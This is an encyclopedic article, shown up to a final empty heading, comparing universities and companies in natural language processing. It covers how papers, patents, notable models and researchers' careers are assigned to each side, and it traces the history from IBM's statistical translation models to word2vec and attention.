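# Universities and companies in natural language processing: papers, patents, models, computing resources and careers

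## How papers, patents, models and careers are assigned to universities or companies

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with human language. Machine translation, web search, automatic summaries and chatbots all use it. Universities and companies both do NLP research, publish at the same conferences and compete for the same graduates. Any comparison of the two depends on how one assigns papers, inventions, models and people to each.

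Current research centers on language models, programs that estimate how likely each possible next word is, given the words before it. Developers usually pretrain a model on a very large body of general text, then adapt it to particular tasks, such as answering questions. Both stages require processing power, or compute, which researchers measure in arithmetic operations or hours of chip time. The model's parameters, or weights, are long lists of numbers that encode what it has learned. A model is open-weight when its developer lets others download the weights, even if the training data and code stay private.

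Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with an agreed scoring method. The state of the art is the best result known on a benchmark at a given date. Many results first appear as preprints, papers posted online before review. Conferences then review and publish the work, and in computing they usually matter more than journals. The main ones in NLP are the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP) and the meeting of the ACL's North American chapter (NAACL). The ACL Anthology, an open archive, holds the papers from all three and from many smaller meetings. A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention for a limited term, and in exchange the applicant must disclose how the invention works.

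Studies of universities and companies compare their output (papers, patents and models), their resources (compute, data and money) and the movement of people between them. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) groups earlier work on NLP under these headings. It describes the relation between universities and companies as co-evolution, meaning that each changes in response to the other. In 2017, after decades of university work on networks that process sequences, Google researchers published the Transformer, a design for neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting their weights). University researchers then rebuilt much of their own work around it. This history does not fit the older linear model of innovation well, because in that model knowledge flows one way, from universities that make discoveries to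 companies that turn them into products.

Universities and companies co-evolve when each influences the other. Growing similarity between their papers is not enough to show this, because both might have adopted the same method for a shared reason, such as cheaper chips. A study also needs evidence of influence in each direction, such as citations, researchers changing employers, or one side using the other's tools.

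### The usual rule for papers

A paper's affiliation comes from the addresses under its authors' names. Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia*, apply the usual rule to 17,783 papers from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, published between 2000 and 2022. They take the first institution each author lists and look up its type in the Research Organization Registry, a public list that sorts organisations into eight types: education, company, facility, nonprofit, government, healthcare, archive and other. Education and healthcare count as academia, because the hospitals that publish in this field are mostly research hospitals. Companies count as industry, and the remaining five types count as neither.

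A paper is classed as academic if all its authors are academic, industrial if they all work at companies, and a cooperation paper if it has at least one of each. A paper with neither kind of author is classed as "other".

Suppose a doctoral student, a professor and a company engineer write a paper together, and the professor lists a university first and a different company second. The paper counts as a cooperation paper because of the engineer. Without the engineer, it would count as academic, because the professor's company post would not be counted.

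Under the rule, 11,965 of the 17,783 papers are academic (67.3%), 1,409 are industrial (7.9%), 3,652 are cooperation (20.5%) and 757 are other (4.3%). In total, 5,061 papers (about 28%) have a company author and 15,617 (88%) have a university author. These shares overlap because both include the cooperation papers.

The written definitions do not clearly cover a paper by a university author and a government scientist. Its authors are not all academic, as the academic group requires, but one is, which rules out "other". Such papers are presumably counted as academic, since the four groups add up to exactly 17,783 and Zhao and colleagues write that they ignore the remaining institution types.

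The share of papers assigned to companies depends heavily on how joint papers are counted. *Exploring the Relationship Between Team Institutional Composition and Novelty in Academic Papers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 14,812 papers from the same three conferences, published between 1979 and 2021, in two ways. Companies have 2,006 papers (13.6%) if only the first author counts, and 4,466 (30%) if any author does. The 4,466 consist of 1,290 papers from companies only and 3,176 mixed papers, written by companies and universities together. (The paper's text gives the mixed papers as 16% of the total, but 3,176 of 14,812 is 21%.) All the company-only papers have a company first author, so about 716 of the 2,006 papers with a company first author are mixed. More than three quarters of the mixed papers therefore have a first author at a university.

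### Why one count finds 28% and another 14%

*The Elephant in the Room* (Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues, 2023) found a company author on only 14% of the papers added to the ACL Anthology in 2022. The study processed 78,187 papers from the whole archive, going back to 1965. Software extracted the affiliations from the text and compared them with the names of the 100 largest technology companies, by market value, on a New York Stock Exchange list. This is half the 28% from the three conferences, although the two studies cover much of the same literature.

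| What counts towards the company share | Papers covered | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All authors at companies | ACL, EMNLP, NAACL, 2000–2022 | 7.9% | Zhao and colleagues, novelty study |
| First author at a company | ACL, EMNLP, NAACL, 1979–2021 | 13.6% | Chen and colleagues |
| Each affiliation, counted separately | ACL, EMNLP, NAACL, 2000–2022 | 19.8% of affiliations | Zhao and colleagues, proximity study |
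| At least one company author | ACL, EMNLP, NAACL, 2000–2022 | 28.5% | Zhao and colleagues, novelty study |
| At least one author at a top-100 listed technology firm | Whole ACL Anthology, 2022 | 14% | Abdalla and colleagues |
| The same | ACL, 2019–2021 | 20% | Abdalla and colleagues |
| The same | EMNLP, 2019–2021 | About 25% | Abdalla and colleagues |
| One random author per paper, checked by hand | ACL, 2022 | 30% of authors | Abdalla and colleagues |

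Part of the gap comes from which venues are counted. The Anthology includes workshops and smaller conferences, while company authors concentrate at the most prestigious conferences. Even with the same list of firms, the share for 2019 to 2021 is 20% at ACL and a quarter at EMNLP. Both studies also leave out NLP papers at general machine learning conferences, a growing body of work that *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) tracks.

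The list of companies lowers the 14% further because it comes from a ranking of publicly traded firms. This excludes private companies such as OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts much of the field's shared models and data. The list also omits some large firms outside the United States and nearly all start-ups. Abdalla and colleagues knew this but preferred a list that others could reproduce to one compiled by hand. Their software also missed some affiliations, especially in older papers, where scanning errors garble the text.

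A manual check suggests that the automatic count may miss some papers with company authors. Abdalla and colleagues picked one author at random from each ACL 2022 paper, never the same person twice, and searched for that author's CV or website. Of the 681 people who remained after withdrawals, 30% worked in industry. A paper whose sampled author works at a company has at least one company author, so the share of such papers was probably 30% or higher. This estimate is rough because CVs show current jobs, and some people will have changed jobs since writing the paper. Still, it is well above the 20% found using the list of firms for the same conference in the previous three years.

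The choice of years has the opposite effect. The 14% covers a single year at the end of a steep rise, while the 28% pools 23 years, in many of which companies published much less. If Zhao and colleagues had reported only 2022, the two figures would probably be further apart. The effect of pooling is limited, though, because the conferences have grown so much that recent years carry more weight. Of the 3,176 mixed papers that Chen and colleagues counted over 43 years, 742 date from 2021.

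The share of papers assigned to companies also depends on which list of companies is used. *What Limits Us?* (2026), a study of the limitations that NLP authors report in their own work, defines a "large company" as one in the Forbes Global 2000 and groups smaller firms with universities. A language model assigned the groups and agreed with a human annotator 90% of the time. This grouping suits a comparison of giant firms with everyone else, but it would be misleading as a measure of industry because it puts papers from start-ups in the same group as papers from universities.

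### Nonprofits, government laboratories and double affiliations

The classification of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, depends on the study. Zhao and colleagues set nonprofits aside. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) uses the same registry but counts only companies as industry, and it groups nonprofits and government laboratories with academia. The hand check of ACL 2022 includes Ai2 among the company names. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) uses US payroll records and counts every employer outside higher education as industry, including nonprofits and hospitals. The NLP studies group hospitals with universities.

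There are enough of these borderline institutions that their classification affects industry's share. Among the 71,046 affiliations in the proximity study by Zhao and colleagues, 5.3% are facilities (largely dedicated research institutes), 2.8% are nonprofits and 1.3% are government bodies, for a total of 9.4%. The payroll definition would count all of them as companies, raising the industry share of affiliations from 19.8% to 29%.

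People with two employers are also hard to assign. Under the first-listed rule, a professor who also works at a company counts only for whichever employer is listed first. Abdalla and colleagues look for company names among all the affiliations on a paper, so a company listed second still counts. Yamauchi and Katsurai likewise call a paper collaborative if it has at least one university and one company affiliation, so a single author with both can make a paper count as a university–company collaboration.

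Assigning a paper to a university or company requires knowing the affiliations listed on it. Yamauchi and Katsurai used the PDFs of 20,549 papers from AAAI and IJCAI, two general AI conferences, because the large publication databases lacked some of the papers and often lacked affiliations. They also had to match variant names, since one department can appear under several. For names that they could not settle with the registry, they used a vote among three automatic classifiers. Four people then spent about 35 hours on the 1,842 names on which the classifiers disagreed.

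### Patents

Patents are assigned by the applicant's name. Zhao and colleagues searched for US inventions in class G06F40, the code for handling natural language data, with application dates from 2000 to 2022. They removed applications that had lapsed or failed and merged related filings into families, which left 25,305. A program then searched the applicants' names for fragments such as "univer" or "edu" to identify universities, and "inc" or "ltd" to identify companies. The researchers used ChatGPT to further check applicants who seemed to be private individuals but appeared more than twice, and reviewed the results by hand. Companies account for about 86% of the total.

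Searching for patents by class code is repeatable, but it defines the field narrowly. Speech recognition and general neural network methods have separate classes, so a patent on a way of training language models may fall outside G06F40. Patent offices also revise their classes more slowly than the technology changes.

Patent counts for recent years always look low because the US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after the earliest filing date. Zhao and colleagues attribute the dip in their 2022 figures to this delay. Even after all applications are published, the counts omit methods that companies keep secret, and they credit a professor's invention to a company if that company filed for the patent.

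### Notable models

Counts of papers give a minor result and a famous model the same weight. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the development of AI, keeps a database of models and marks some of them as notable. A model qualifies if it meets any one of these tests:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
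- more than a million monthly users;
- state-of-the-art performance, normally on a recognised benchmark;
- comparable historical importance, or equal notability in the judgement of Epoch's staff.

A benchmark counts as recognised if it has at least 100 citations, has at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or was published in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. The staff may also accept other convincing evidence that a model was the best of its time at a task of real interest.

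Some of these tests favour companies. Few university groups run a product with a million users. The cost threshold also rises with the cost of the most expensive model. If that model cost $500 million, another must cost $5 million to qualify on cost alone. University work can still qualify through citations or benchmark results, though 5,000 citations usually take years to gather. Such a list records who built the prominent systems but is a poor guide to who had the ideas behind them.

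The rule for joint work also differs from the one for papers. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026), which republishes the list, counts a model as a collaboration between industry and academia when at least 30% of its authors come from each side. If a team had nine company researchers and one doctoral student, its paper would therefore be classed as a cooperation paper, but its model would be classed as an industry model. Our World in Data also groups combinations of organisation types as "other" when they have fewer than 20 notable models between them.

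Coverage is thinner for earlier years. In June 2026, Epoch AI's full database held 3,545 models, including 1,801 language models from 2018 onwards but only 131 from between 2010 and 2018. It held 215 models from before 2010 across all branches of AI, taken mainly from textbooks and reviews. University and company shares for the early years therefore rest on a small sample of systems that later writers thought worth mentioning.

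### Careers

Many studies track researchers' careers through the affiliations on their successive papers, which works as long as they keep publishing. Akcigit and colleagues found that AI researchers publish far fewer papers after leaving universities for other employers, so they appear less often in the publication record just after the move these studies are meant to detect.

Akcigit and colleagues matched paper authors to the earnings records that US employers file for unemployment insurance. This let them follow 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021, including those who had stopped publishing. People enter the data when they publish their first paper, and count as AI researchers if they have published more in AI or a neighbouring topic than in any other field. The match succeeded for 63% of paper-author pairs. The records cover only the United States, leave out some doctoral stipends,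 and do not separate NLP from the rest of AI.

In this dataset, universities' share of American AI research depends heavily on what is counted. By about 2019, employers outside higher education accounted for 32% of AI papers, 68% of AI researchers and 95% of AI patents, so universities appear dominant only in the count of papers.

Online job profiles are a third source. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, linked authors from 89 computer science conferences to the education and work histories that people post on a professional network. Their sample has about 150,000 researchers, out of almost 900,000 author names, and extends well beyond the United States. It includes only people with a profile and depends on what they choose to report. They assign students to their university until graduation, even if a doctoral student is on a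 company internship, and everyone else to the main employer in their profile.

Akcigit and colleagues use payroll data to assign each person to their highest-paying job, so a professor whose company salary comes to exceed their university salary is counted as moving to industry, even if they keep the university job. Among AI researchers whose main job was academic, 9.9% held more than one job from 2001 to 2016 and 11.5% from 2017 to 2021. The true figures are probably higher, because consulting fees are reported on a different tax form and don't appear in these records.

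## Before 2013: university papers, company laboratories and company patents

Statistical NLP grew largely out of research on speech recognition in company laboratories. In the 1970s Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center, in New York State, began to treat transcription as a probability problem, looking for the sequence of words most likely to have produced a recording. Most university researchers at the time wrote grammars and dictionaries by hand. IBM could give its staff large computers and a great deal of machine-readable text. In the late 1980s members of the group applied the same approach to translation.

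### IBM's translation models

Peter Brown and three IBM colleagues described the method in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (1993). They trained it on about 1.8 million sentence pairs from Canadian parliamentary debates, which are published in both English and French.

To translate a French sentence f, the program searches for the English sentence e with the highest value of P(e) × P(f | e). A language model is used to calculate P(e), how likely e is as a piece of English, and a translation model is used to calculate P(f | e), how likely f is as a French version of e. By Bayes' rule, the e that maximises this product is the most probable translation of f. Splitting the problem this way lets developers train the language model on English text alone, which is much easier to find than translated text.

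The translation model is harder to train because the sentence pairs do not show which word translates which. The IBM group called the set of links between words an alignment. The simplest version, Model 1, estimates a table of the probabilities that each English word produces each French word. To score a French sentence, the program adds up each French word's probabilities under all the words in the English sentence. It then multiplies these sums together and adjusts for sentence length.

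Two short sentence pairs show how training works: "the house" with "la maison", and "the flower" with "la fleur". The program starts by treating all three French words as equally likely translations of every English word. It therefore splits the credit for each French word evenly between the two English words in its pair. "The" gets half a count of "la" from each pair, plus half a count each of "maison" and "fleur", so its probability of producing "la" rises from a third to a half. "House" is now twice as likely as "the" to produce "maison", so in the next round it gets two thirds of the credit for that word.

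| Round | the → la | the → maison | house → la | house → maison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

With further rounds, the probabilities for "the → la" and "house → maison" both approach 1, although the program started with no dictionary. (The example leaves out an empty English word that the full model uses for French words with no counterpart.)

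Model 2 also accounts for where words appear in the sentence. Model 3 adds an estimate of how many French words each English word tends to produce; for example, "not" usually becomes both "ne" and "pas". Models 4 and 5 handle word order better, and Model 5 stops the program from assigning probability to impossible arrangements, such as two words in the same position.

### Government tests and shared data

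The US government paid for much of the early statistical work, in companies as well as universities. DARPA, the research agency of the Defense Department, funded part of IBM's translation project and tested the resulting system against others. It also supported competitions in which every team did the same task and was scored in the same way. In the Message Understanding Conferences, which ran from 1987 to 1997, programs read short reports and filled in forms about the events described. In 1991, they had to identify details such as the attackers, the target and the weapon in news about terrorism in Latin America. General Electric and the research company BBN took part, as did New York University and the University of Massachusetts. A second programme, the Air Travel Information System, tested programs on spoken questions about flights.

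These competitions used a common score, which let funders compare very different systems. They favoured statistical methods because a developer with training data could raise the score without writing a new rule for each case. Universities supplied much of the data. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania built the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with the grammatical structure of each sentence marked by hand. In 1992 the university began hosting the Linguistic Data Consortium, which DARPA helped to start. The consortium distributes text and speech collections to its members, which allowed university groups to train and test on the same material as company laboratories.

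Ashton Anderson, Dan McFarland and Dan Jurafsky traced the effect of the government programmes in *Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (2012). They used a program to sort papers in the ACL Anthology from 1980 to 2008 into topics by vocabulary, then followed authors as they moved between topics. They distinguished four periods: early NLP until 1988, the government evaluations from 1989 to 1994, a transition until 2001, and closer integration between topics from 2002. They found that the evaluations brought new people into the field and linked its older topics to the later probabilistic ones.

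This is good evidence that research topics and authors moved with the funding, but it cannot show how the field would have developed without that funding. Some authors may also appear to be newcomers only because of what the archive contains. The Anthology includes proceedings from government workshops, so speech researchers who attended them appear there even if they normally published elsewhere.

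### From university software to Google Translate

IBM published the mathematics of its models but did not release its software. In 1999 a team at a summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University rebuilt the models as free programs, and Franz Och, then at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, extended them. In 2003 Och, Philipp Koehn and Daniel Marcu, all at the University of Southern California, published an influential method that translates short phrases instead of single words. The method still used IBM-style alignments to find the phrases.

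Och joined Google in 2004. The next year Google's system scored highest for both Arabic and Chinese in the translation evaluation run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. In April 2006 Google launched its own statistical translation service, at first between Arabic and English. It kept using software from Systran, a company whose system relied on hand-written rules, for other languages for a time.

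Google mostly contributed scale. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google described language models trained on up to two trillion words and reported that translations kept improving as they added text. Few universities could store or process that much text. The ideas behind Google Translate had passed from a company laboratory to universities and back to a company, with public funding at several points.

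### Company authors in the 1990s

Companies nevertheless wrote few of the field's papers. Abdalla and colleagues found that 1.5% of Anthology papers in 1995 had an author from a large technology company, and only 5% did in 2017. They describe their work as the first statistical study of NLP publishing to focus on companies. Earlier histories had other aims. Joseph Mariani and colleagues, for example, compiled about 65,000 speech and language papers from 34 conferences and journals, covering 1965 to 2015, for *The NLP4NLP Corpus* (2019) and used them to study authorship, collaboration and citations.

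The 1.5% is best read as a minimum, because the list of firms used for the count suits the 2020s better than the 1990s. Only 45 of the 100 firms appear anywhere in the archive. Bell Laboratories and BBN, both prominent in speech and language research in 1995, now belong to Nokia and the defence company RTX respectively, so a search for today's company names would probably miss them. Universities would still have most of the papers even if the figure were much higher. IBM influenced translation through a handful of publications, so a count of papers barely reflects its influence.

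### Who holds the patents

The patent record is almost the reverse of the publication record. The table below shows how the 25,305 US patents and applications that Zhao and colleagues collected in the language-processing class, filed from 2000 to 2022, are divided. The last column gives the shares of conference papers from the same years.

| Applicant or author group | Patents | Share of patents | Share of papers |
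|---|---|---|---|
| Companies only | 21,669 | 85.6% | 7.9% |
| Individuals | 2,932 | 11.6% | None |
| Universities only | 470 | 1.9% | 67.3% |
| Companies and universities jointly | 71 | 0.3% | 20.5% |
| Other | 163 | 0.6% | 4.3% |

Companies hold about 46 language processing patents for every one that universities hold. Universities patent little in most fields, and even less in this one. Zhao and colleagues put universities' share of all US patents at just under 4%, roughly twice their share in language processing.

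Until September 2012, US law generally required inventors to apply in their own names, even when they had agreed to transfer the patent to an employer. Some of the 2,932 patents listed under individuals may therefore be company inventions whose later transfer is missing from the database. If so, the true company share is somewhat higher than 85.6%.

Joint work rarely leads to joint patents. In the subset that Zhao and colleagues used for their statistical tests, papers involve an average of 1.84 institutions and patents 1.05, although the teams are similar in size (3.8 authors and 3.3 inventors). US law gives companies a reason to avoid co-owning patents. Unless a contract forbids it, each co-owner may license the patent to anyone without asking the other, so a university could license a shared invention to its partner's competitor.

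### Worldwide counts

In a broader search, Al-Khalifa, AlOmar and AlOlyyan (2024) found 302,934 patent documents in the Lens, a database that covers many national offices. Their paper, *Natural Language Processing Patents Landscape Analysis*, searched titles, abstracts and claims for terms such as "machine translation", "chatbot" and "speech recognition", and also searched by the class code for language data. Only 8.4% of the results carried that code. Speech recognition was the largest group, with 39,398 patents. A different search by Chen and colleagues (2023), listed in Zhao and colleagues' review of earlier work, found 171,717 NLP patents. Counts of NLP patents therefore differ more than tenfold depending on the search.

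The largest patent holders are companies in every version. In the Lens data, IBM has 16,103 patents, Microsoft 11,077 and Google 6,033, with Samsung close behind. The first three together hold 11% of the total. On the separate list of academic institutions, the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has the most, with 44. That list is unreliable because it includes CollegeNET, an American software company, and Alibaba's DAMO Academy, a company laboratory, which suggests that the researchers selected institutions by words in their names. Companies do hold more patents than universities, but these figures probably exaggerate the gap.

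More of the patents were filed in the United States and China than anywhere else. Spain also ranks high, although it has few large language-technology firms. One likely reason is that the Spanish patent office publishes translations of European patents as separate documents, so a single invention can appear more than once. Broad search terms also bring in irrelevant material. The oldest item is a 1908 British patent for a foreign-language conversation book, and the most cited is about communications networks.

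Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, avoided keywords. They trained a language model on patents that people had labelled by hand, then used it to sort granted patents into branches of AI. On 249 test patents, every one that it marked as NLP was correct, and it found 94% of the true cases. Their ranking of the largest NLP holders covers US patents from 1976 to 2023 and Chinese patents from 2010 to 2023:

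| Rank | US patents | Chinese patents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | IBM | Baidu |
| 2 | Microsoft | Tencent |
| 3 | Google | Microsoft |
| 4 | SAP | Ping An |
| 5 | Oracle | Alibaba |
| 6 | Amazon | IBM |
| 7 | Facebook | Google |
| 8 | Yahoo | Huawei |
| 9 | AT&T | Advanced New Technologies |
| 10 | Fujitsu | Tsinghua University |

Universities play a larger part in Chinese AI patenting than in American AI patenting, though less so in NLP. Tsinghua is the only university among the ten largest holders of NLP patents in China, while universities hold six of the top ten places in machine learning and five in computer vision. The top ten in NLP also includes three American companies, while the top ten in machine learning has none.

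US grants in NLP rose steadily to 7,930 in 2020 and then fell moderately, while grants in China grew slowly until 2020 and sharply afterwards.

China leads in total AI patents in large part because its patent system is so big. *Patents highlights*, from the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), records 1.8 million patent applications in China in 2024 across all technologies, more than three times the US number. Fang and colleagues found that China granted almost four times as many patents as the United States in 2023, both in AI and overall. AI patents made up about a fifth of the total in each country.

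China accounted for 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and the United States for 12.1%, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Yet US patents still receive more than half of all citations from later AI patents, partly because American companies began earlier and their patents have had longer to gather citations. Definitions of AI also differ widely. Stanford HAI counts 131,121 AI patents worldwide in 2024, while Fang and colleagues count 183,302 in China alone for 2023.

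### Language-model patents since 2023

Patents on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, have multiplied since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) counts 37,808 inventions published in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. An invention filed in several countries counts once, as a single patent family. The report's chapter on recent trends, *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, counts 881 families for large language models in 2023 and more than 14,100 in 2025. Many of the patents published in 2025 date from 2023 and early 2024 because publication is usually delayed.

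SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications and investment group, holds the most patent families, with 2,985, and filed nearly all of them in 2023. Google has 1,083, Microsoft 865 and IBM 821. Chinese research institutions now hold comparable numbers, including 1,396 at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and 903 at Zhejiang University. These totals also include patents on images, video and other media, where Chinese universities have long patented more than in language, so they do not show that universities have caught up with companies in NLP.

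Only about 9% of the generative AI patent families published in 2025 had appeared in two or more jurisdictions. Filing in several jurisdictions is a common sign that the owner expects commercial value. Chinese applicants account for most of the families and usually file only at home. Some recent families may still be extended to other countries, since companies often file in their home market first.

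### Why companies patent work they also publish

A company can publish a method and still have the right to stop others from using it, if it applies for a patent in time. Google's patent on the Transformer is the best-known case in NLP. The company filed a provisional application on 23 May 2017, about three weeks before its researchers posted the paper *Attention Is All You Need*. Filing first matters because European law generally refuses a patent on anything already public, even if the inventors disclosed it themselves. The United States gives inventors a year to file after their own disclosure. Google received the US patent in October 2019.

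The patent and the paper name the same eight people, but a bibliometric study would classify the paper as a university–company collaboration and the patent as belonging to Google alone. One author, Aidan Gomez, had worked on the project as an intern and gave the University of Toronto as his affiliation, which makes the paper a collaboration under the usual rule.

Publishing brings a company benefits that a patent cannot. Zhao and colleagues note that outside developers help maintain and improve open software, and that a company gains knowledge through collaboration. Papers also help a company recruit researchers who want their work to be known. Once a method is public, competitors can no longer patent it.

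The patent then serves mainly as a defence. WIPO's *Patent Landscape Report* on generative AI, published in 2024, explains the large technology companies' filings as protection against other firms' licence claims. A company with many patents can countersue or settle by exchanging licences. Google also released Transformer software under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives users the right to use any Google patents that the code itself requires. A user who sues, claiming that the code infringes a patent, loses that right.

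Many of the same people produce both papers and patents. A 2020 study by Kazuyuki Motohashi, as summarised by the US technology policy institute ITIF, linked patents to scientific articles. The study found that 27% of AI patents had an inventor who had also published an academic AI paper, compared with less than 10% of patents in general. Patents with such an inventor also received more citations.

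### Value, enforcement and secrecy

Patent counts, like paper counts, do not reflect differences in value. Stanford University owned the patent on PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages, and licensed it to the company for shares that the university later sold for about $336 million. A table of patent holders would count the PageRank patent as one university patent.

Fang and colleagues estimate a patent's value from how the company's share price moves around the patent's date. In both countries, investors valued AI patents above others, and NLP was among the branches with the largest difference. The method works only for companies listed on a stock exchange, so it cannot value patents held by universities or start-ups.

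Citations are a rougher guide, but they include universities. Fang and colleagues compared how often companies and research institutions cite each other's AI patents, adjusting for the number of patents each group holds. In the United States, companies scored 0.475 for citing institutions and 0.525 for citing other companies, where equal treatment would give 0.5 for each. By this measure, a university patent is almost as likely as a company patent to influence a company's later filings. American institutions mainly cite other institutions (0.898), which fits Fang and colleagues' comparison of American universities to an "ivory tower", but companies' use of university patents does not fit it.

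Their conclusion that private firms in China draw more on the state sector than on one another needs more caution. It is based on adding the scores for research institutions (0.212) and state-owned companies (0.321), which gives 0.533, against 0.467 for private firms. If private firms treated all three groups equally, however, the two state groups would have a combined score of 0.667. Private firms therefore cite state-sector patents somewhat less than the number of those patents would predict.

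A patent's owner may also be unable to enforce it, or may choose not to. Only about a third of the patents in the Lens data were active, meaning granted and in force. Even an active patent may fail in court. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) the US Supreme Court ruled that running an abstract idea on a computer does not make it patentable, and judges have since struck down many software patents. Other patents are not enforced. Google's 2019 patent on the Transformer did not stop OpenAI, Meta and hundreds of university groups from building on it. Whether a model infringes would depend on the exact wording of the claims. Google's first patent describes a network with both an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output, while most chatbots use only a decoder.

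OpenAI's patent count gives little idea of the scale of its research. The company appears to have filed no patents until early 2023, after ChatGPT's public release, and by late 2025 it had 35 filings worldwide. These cover product features such as code generation and text editing, and WIPO concludes that OpenAI still relies mainly on trade secrets and speed. State Grid, the Chinese electricity company, holds 1,144 generative AI patent families, more than thirty times OpenAI's total.

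## 2013 to 2017: neural networks and the move of researchers to companies

In March 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, a company with three employees and no product. Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, had founded it in 2012 with two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. That year the three had used a neural network to win an image-recognition competition by a wide margin. All three joined Google, and Hinton kept a part-time role at the university. Akcigit and colleagues treat the sale as an early sign that AI research was moving from universities to firms with large amounts of computing power.

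Toronto's methods had reached companies earlier, through speech recognition. Around 2010 Hinton's doctoral students George Dahl, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and Navdeep Jaitly took these methods to speech groups at Microsoft, IBM and Google, mostly as interns. In 2012 the university and the three companies published a joint paper reporting that neural networks recognised speech more accurately than the older statistical models. Work on written language followed over the next five years, and both universities and companies contributed to nearly every step.

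### Word vectors

A neural network calculates with numbers, so it needs each word in numerical form. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the University of Montreal described a language model that learned a list of numbers, or vector, for each word while learning to predict the next word. Words with similar uses got similar vectors, so what the model learned about "cat" partly carried over to "dog". Training was very slow on the computers of the time.

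Tomas Mikolov worked on faster neural language models as a doctoral student at Brno University of Technology in the Czech Republic, then joined Google. In 2013 he and his Google colleagues released word2vec, a program that learns word vectors without most of the network used in neural language models. In its best-known version, the program learns to distinguish words that occur near a given word from words picked at random.

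To score a word w and a possible neighbour c, the program multiplies the matching entries of their vectors and adds up the results, written w · c. It converts the score into a probability with the function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), so a score of 0 gives 50% and a score of 2 gives 88%. For each real pair, the program also picks k random words, n₁ to nₖ, and adjusts the vectors to increase

log σ(w · c) + log σ(−w · n₁) + … + log σ(−w · nₖ).

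The first term pulls together the vectors of words that appear near each other in the text, and the other terms push the vectors of random pairs apart. The resulting vectors capture some relations between words. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a point close to "queen".

Google released the code, along with vectors for three million words and phrases, trained on about 100 billion words of news. Few university groups had that much text, but any group could download the vectors.

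University researchers then worked out why the method succeeded. In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg, at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, showed that with long enough vectors the training above leads to

w · c = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ] − log k.

The fraction compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. Kenneth Church of Bell Laboratories and the lexicographer Patrick Hanks had introduced this measure to the field around 1990. In further experiments with Ido Dagan, Levy and Goldberg found that older methods based on counting words did about as well as word2vec once they tuned both the same way. Much of word2vec's advantage therefore came from its speed and settings.

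### From whole-sentence vectors to attention

In 2014 two groups published similar designs for neural translation. Kyunghyun Cho, Bengio and colleagues, mostly at Montreal, posted theirs in June. Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google followed in September with what they called sequence-to-sequence learning.

In both designs, one network, the encoder, reads the source sentence a word at a time and updates a vector at each step. A second network, the decoder, starts from the final vector and writes the translation. At each step it estimates how likely every word in its vocabulary is to come next, given the vector and the words so far. The probability of a whole translation e of a sentence f is the product of these estimates:

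P(e | f) = P(e₁ | f) × P(e₂ | f, e₁) × P(e₃ | f, e₁, e₂) × …

IBM's method had needed separate language and translation models. Here, developers train the encoder and decoder together on pairs of sentences.

The Montreal group used its network to score phrases inside an existing statistical system, while the Google team used networks to translate whole sentences. Five of Google's networks together scored 34.8 BLEU on an English–French test, against 33.3 for a phrase-based system. BLEU, which IBM introduced in 2002, measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with human translations. Training a network took about ten days on eight graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Google's networks used long short-term memory, a type of memory unit that Sepp Hochreiter of the Technical University of Munich and Jürgen Schmidhuber had published in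 1997.

The encoder had to compress every sentence into a vector of the same length, and the Montreal group found that its translations got worse as sentences got longer. Dzmitry Bahdanau, a student from Jacobs University Bremen on an internship in Montreal, worked on a solution with Cho and Bengio. They published it in September 2014 too. Their network keeps a vector for every source word. Before writing each new word, it gives each source word j a score sⱼ for its relevance at that point, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

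weight of word j = exp(sⱼ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …].

The decoder then uses the weighted average of the source vectors. Suppose it is translating "la maison" and is about to write "house". If "la" scores 0 and "maison" scores 3, the weights are about 5% and 95%, so the average is close to the vector for "maison". In this procedure, called attention, the network learns to score words from translated sentences alone, without being told which words correspond, much as IBM's Model 1 learned its alignments. Bahdanau and colleagues called the result a soft alignment.

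### Google's 2016 system and the Transformer

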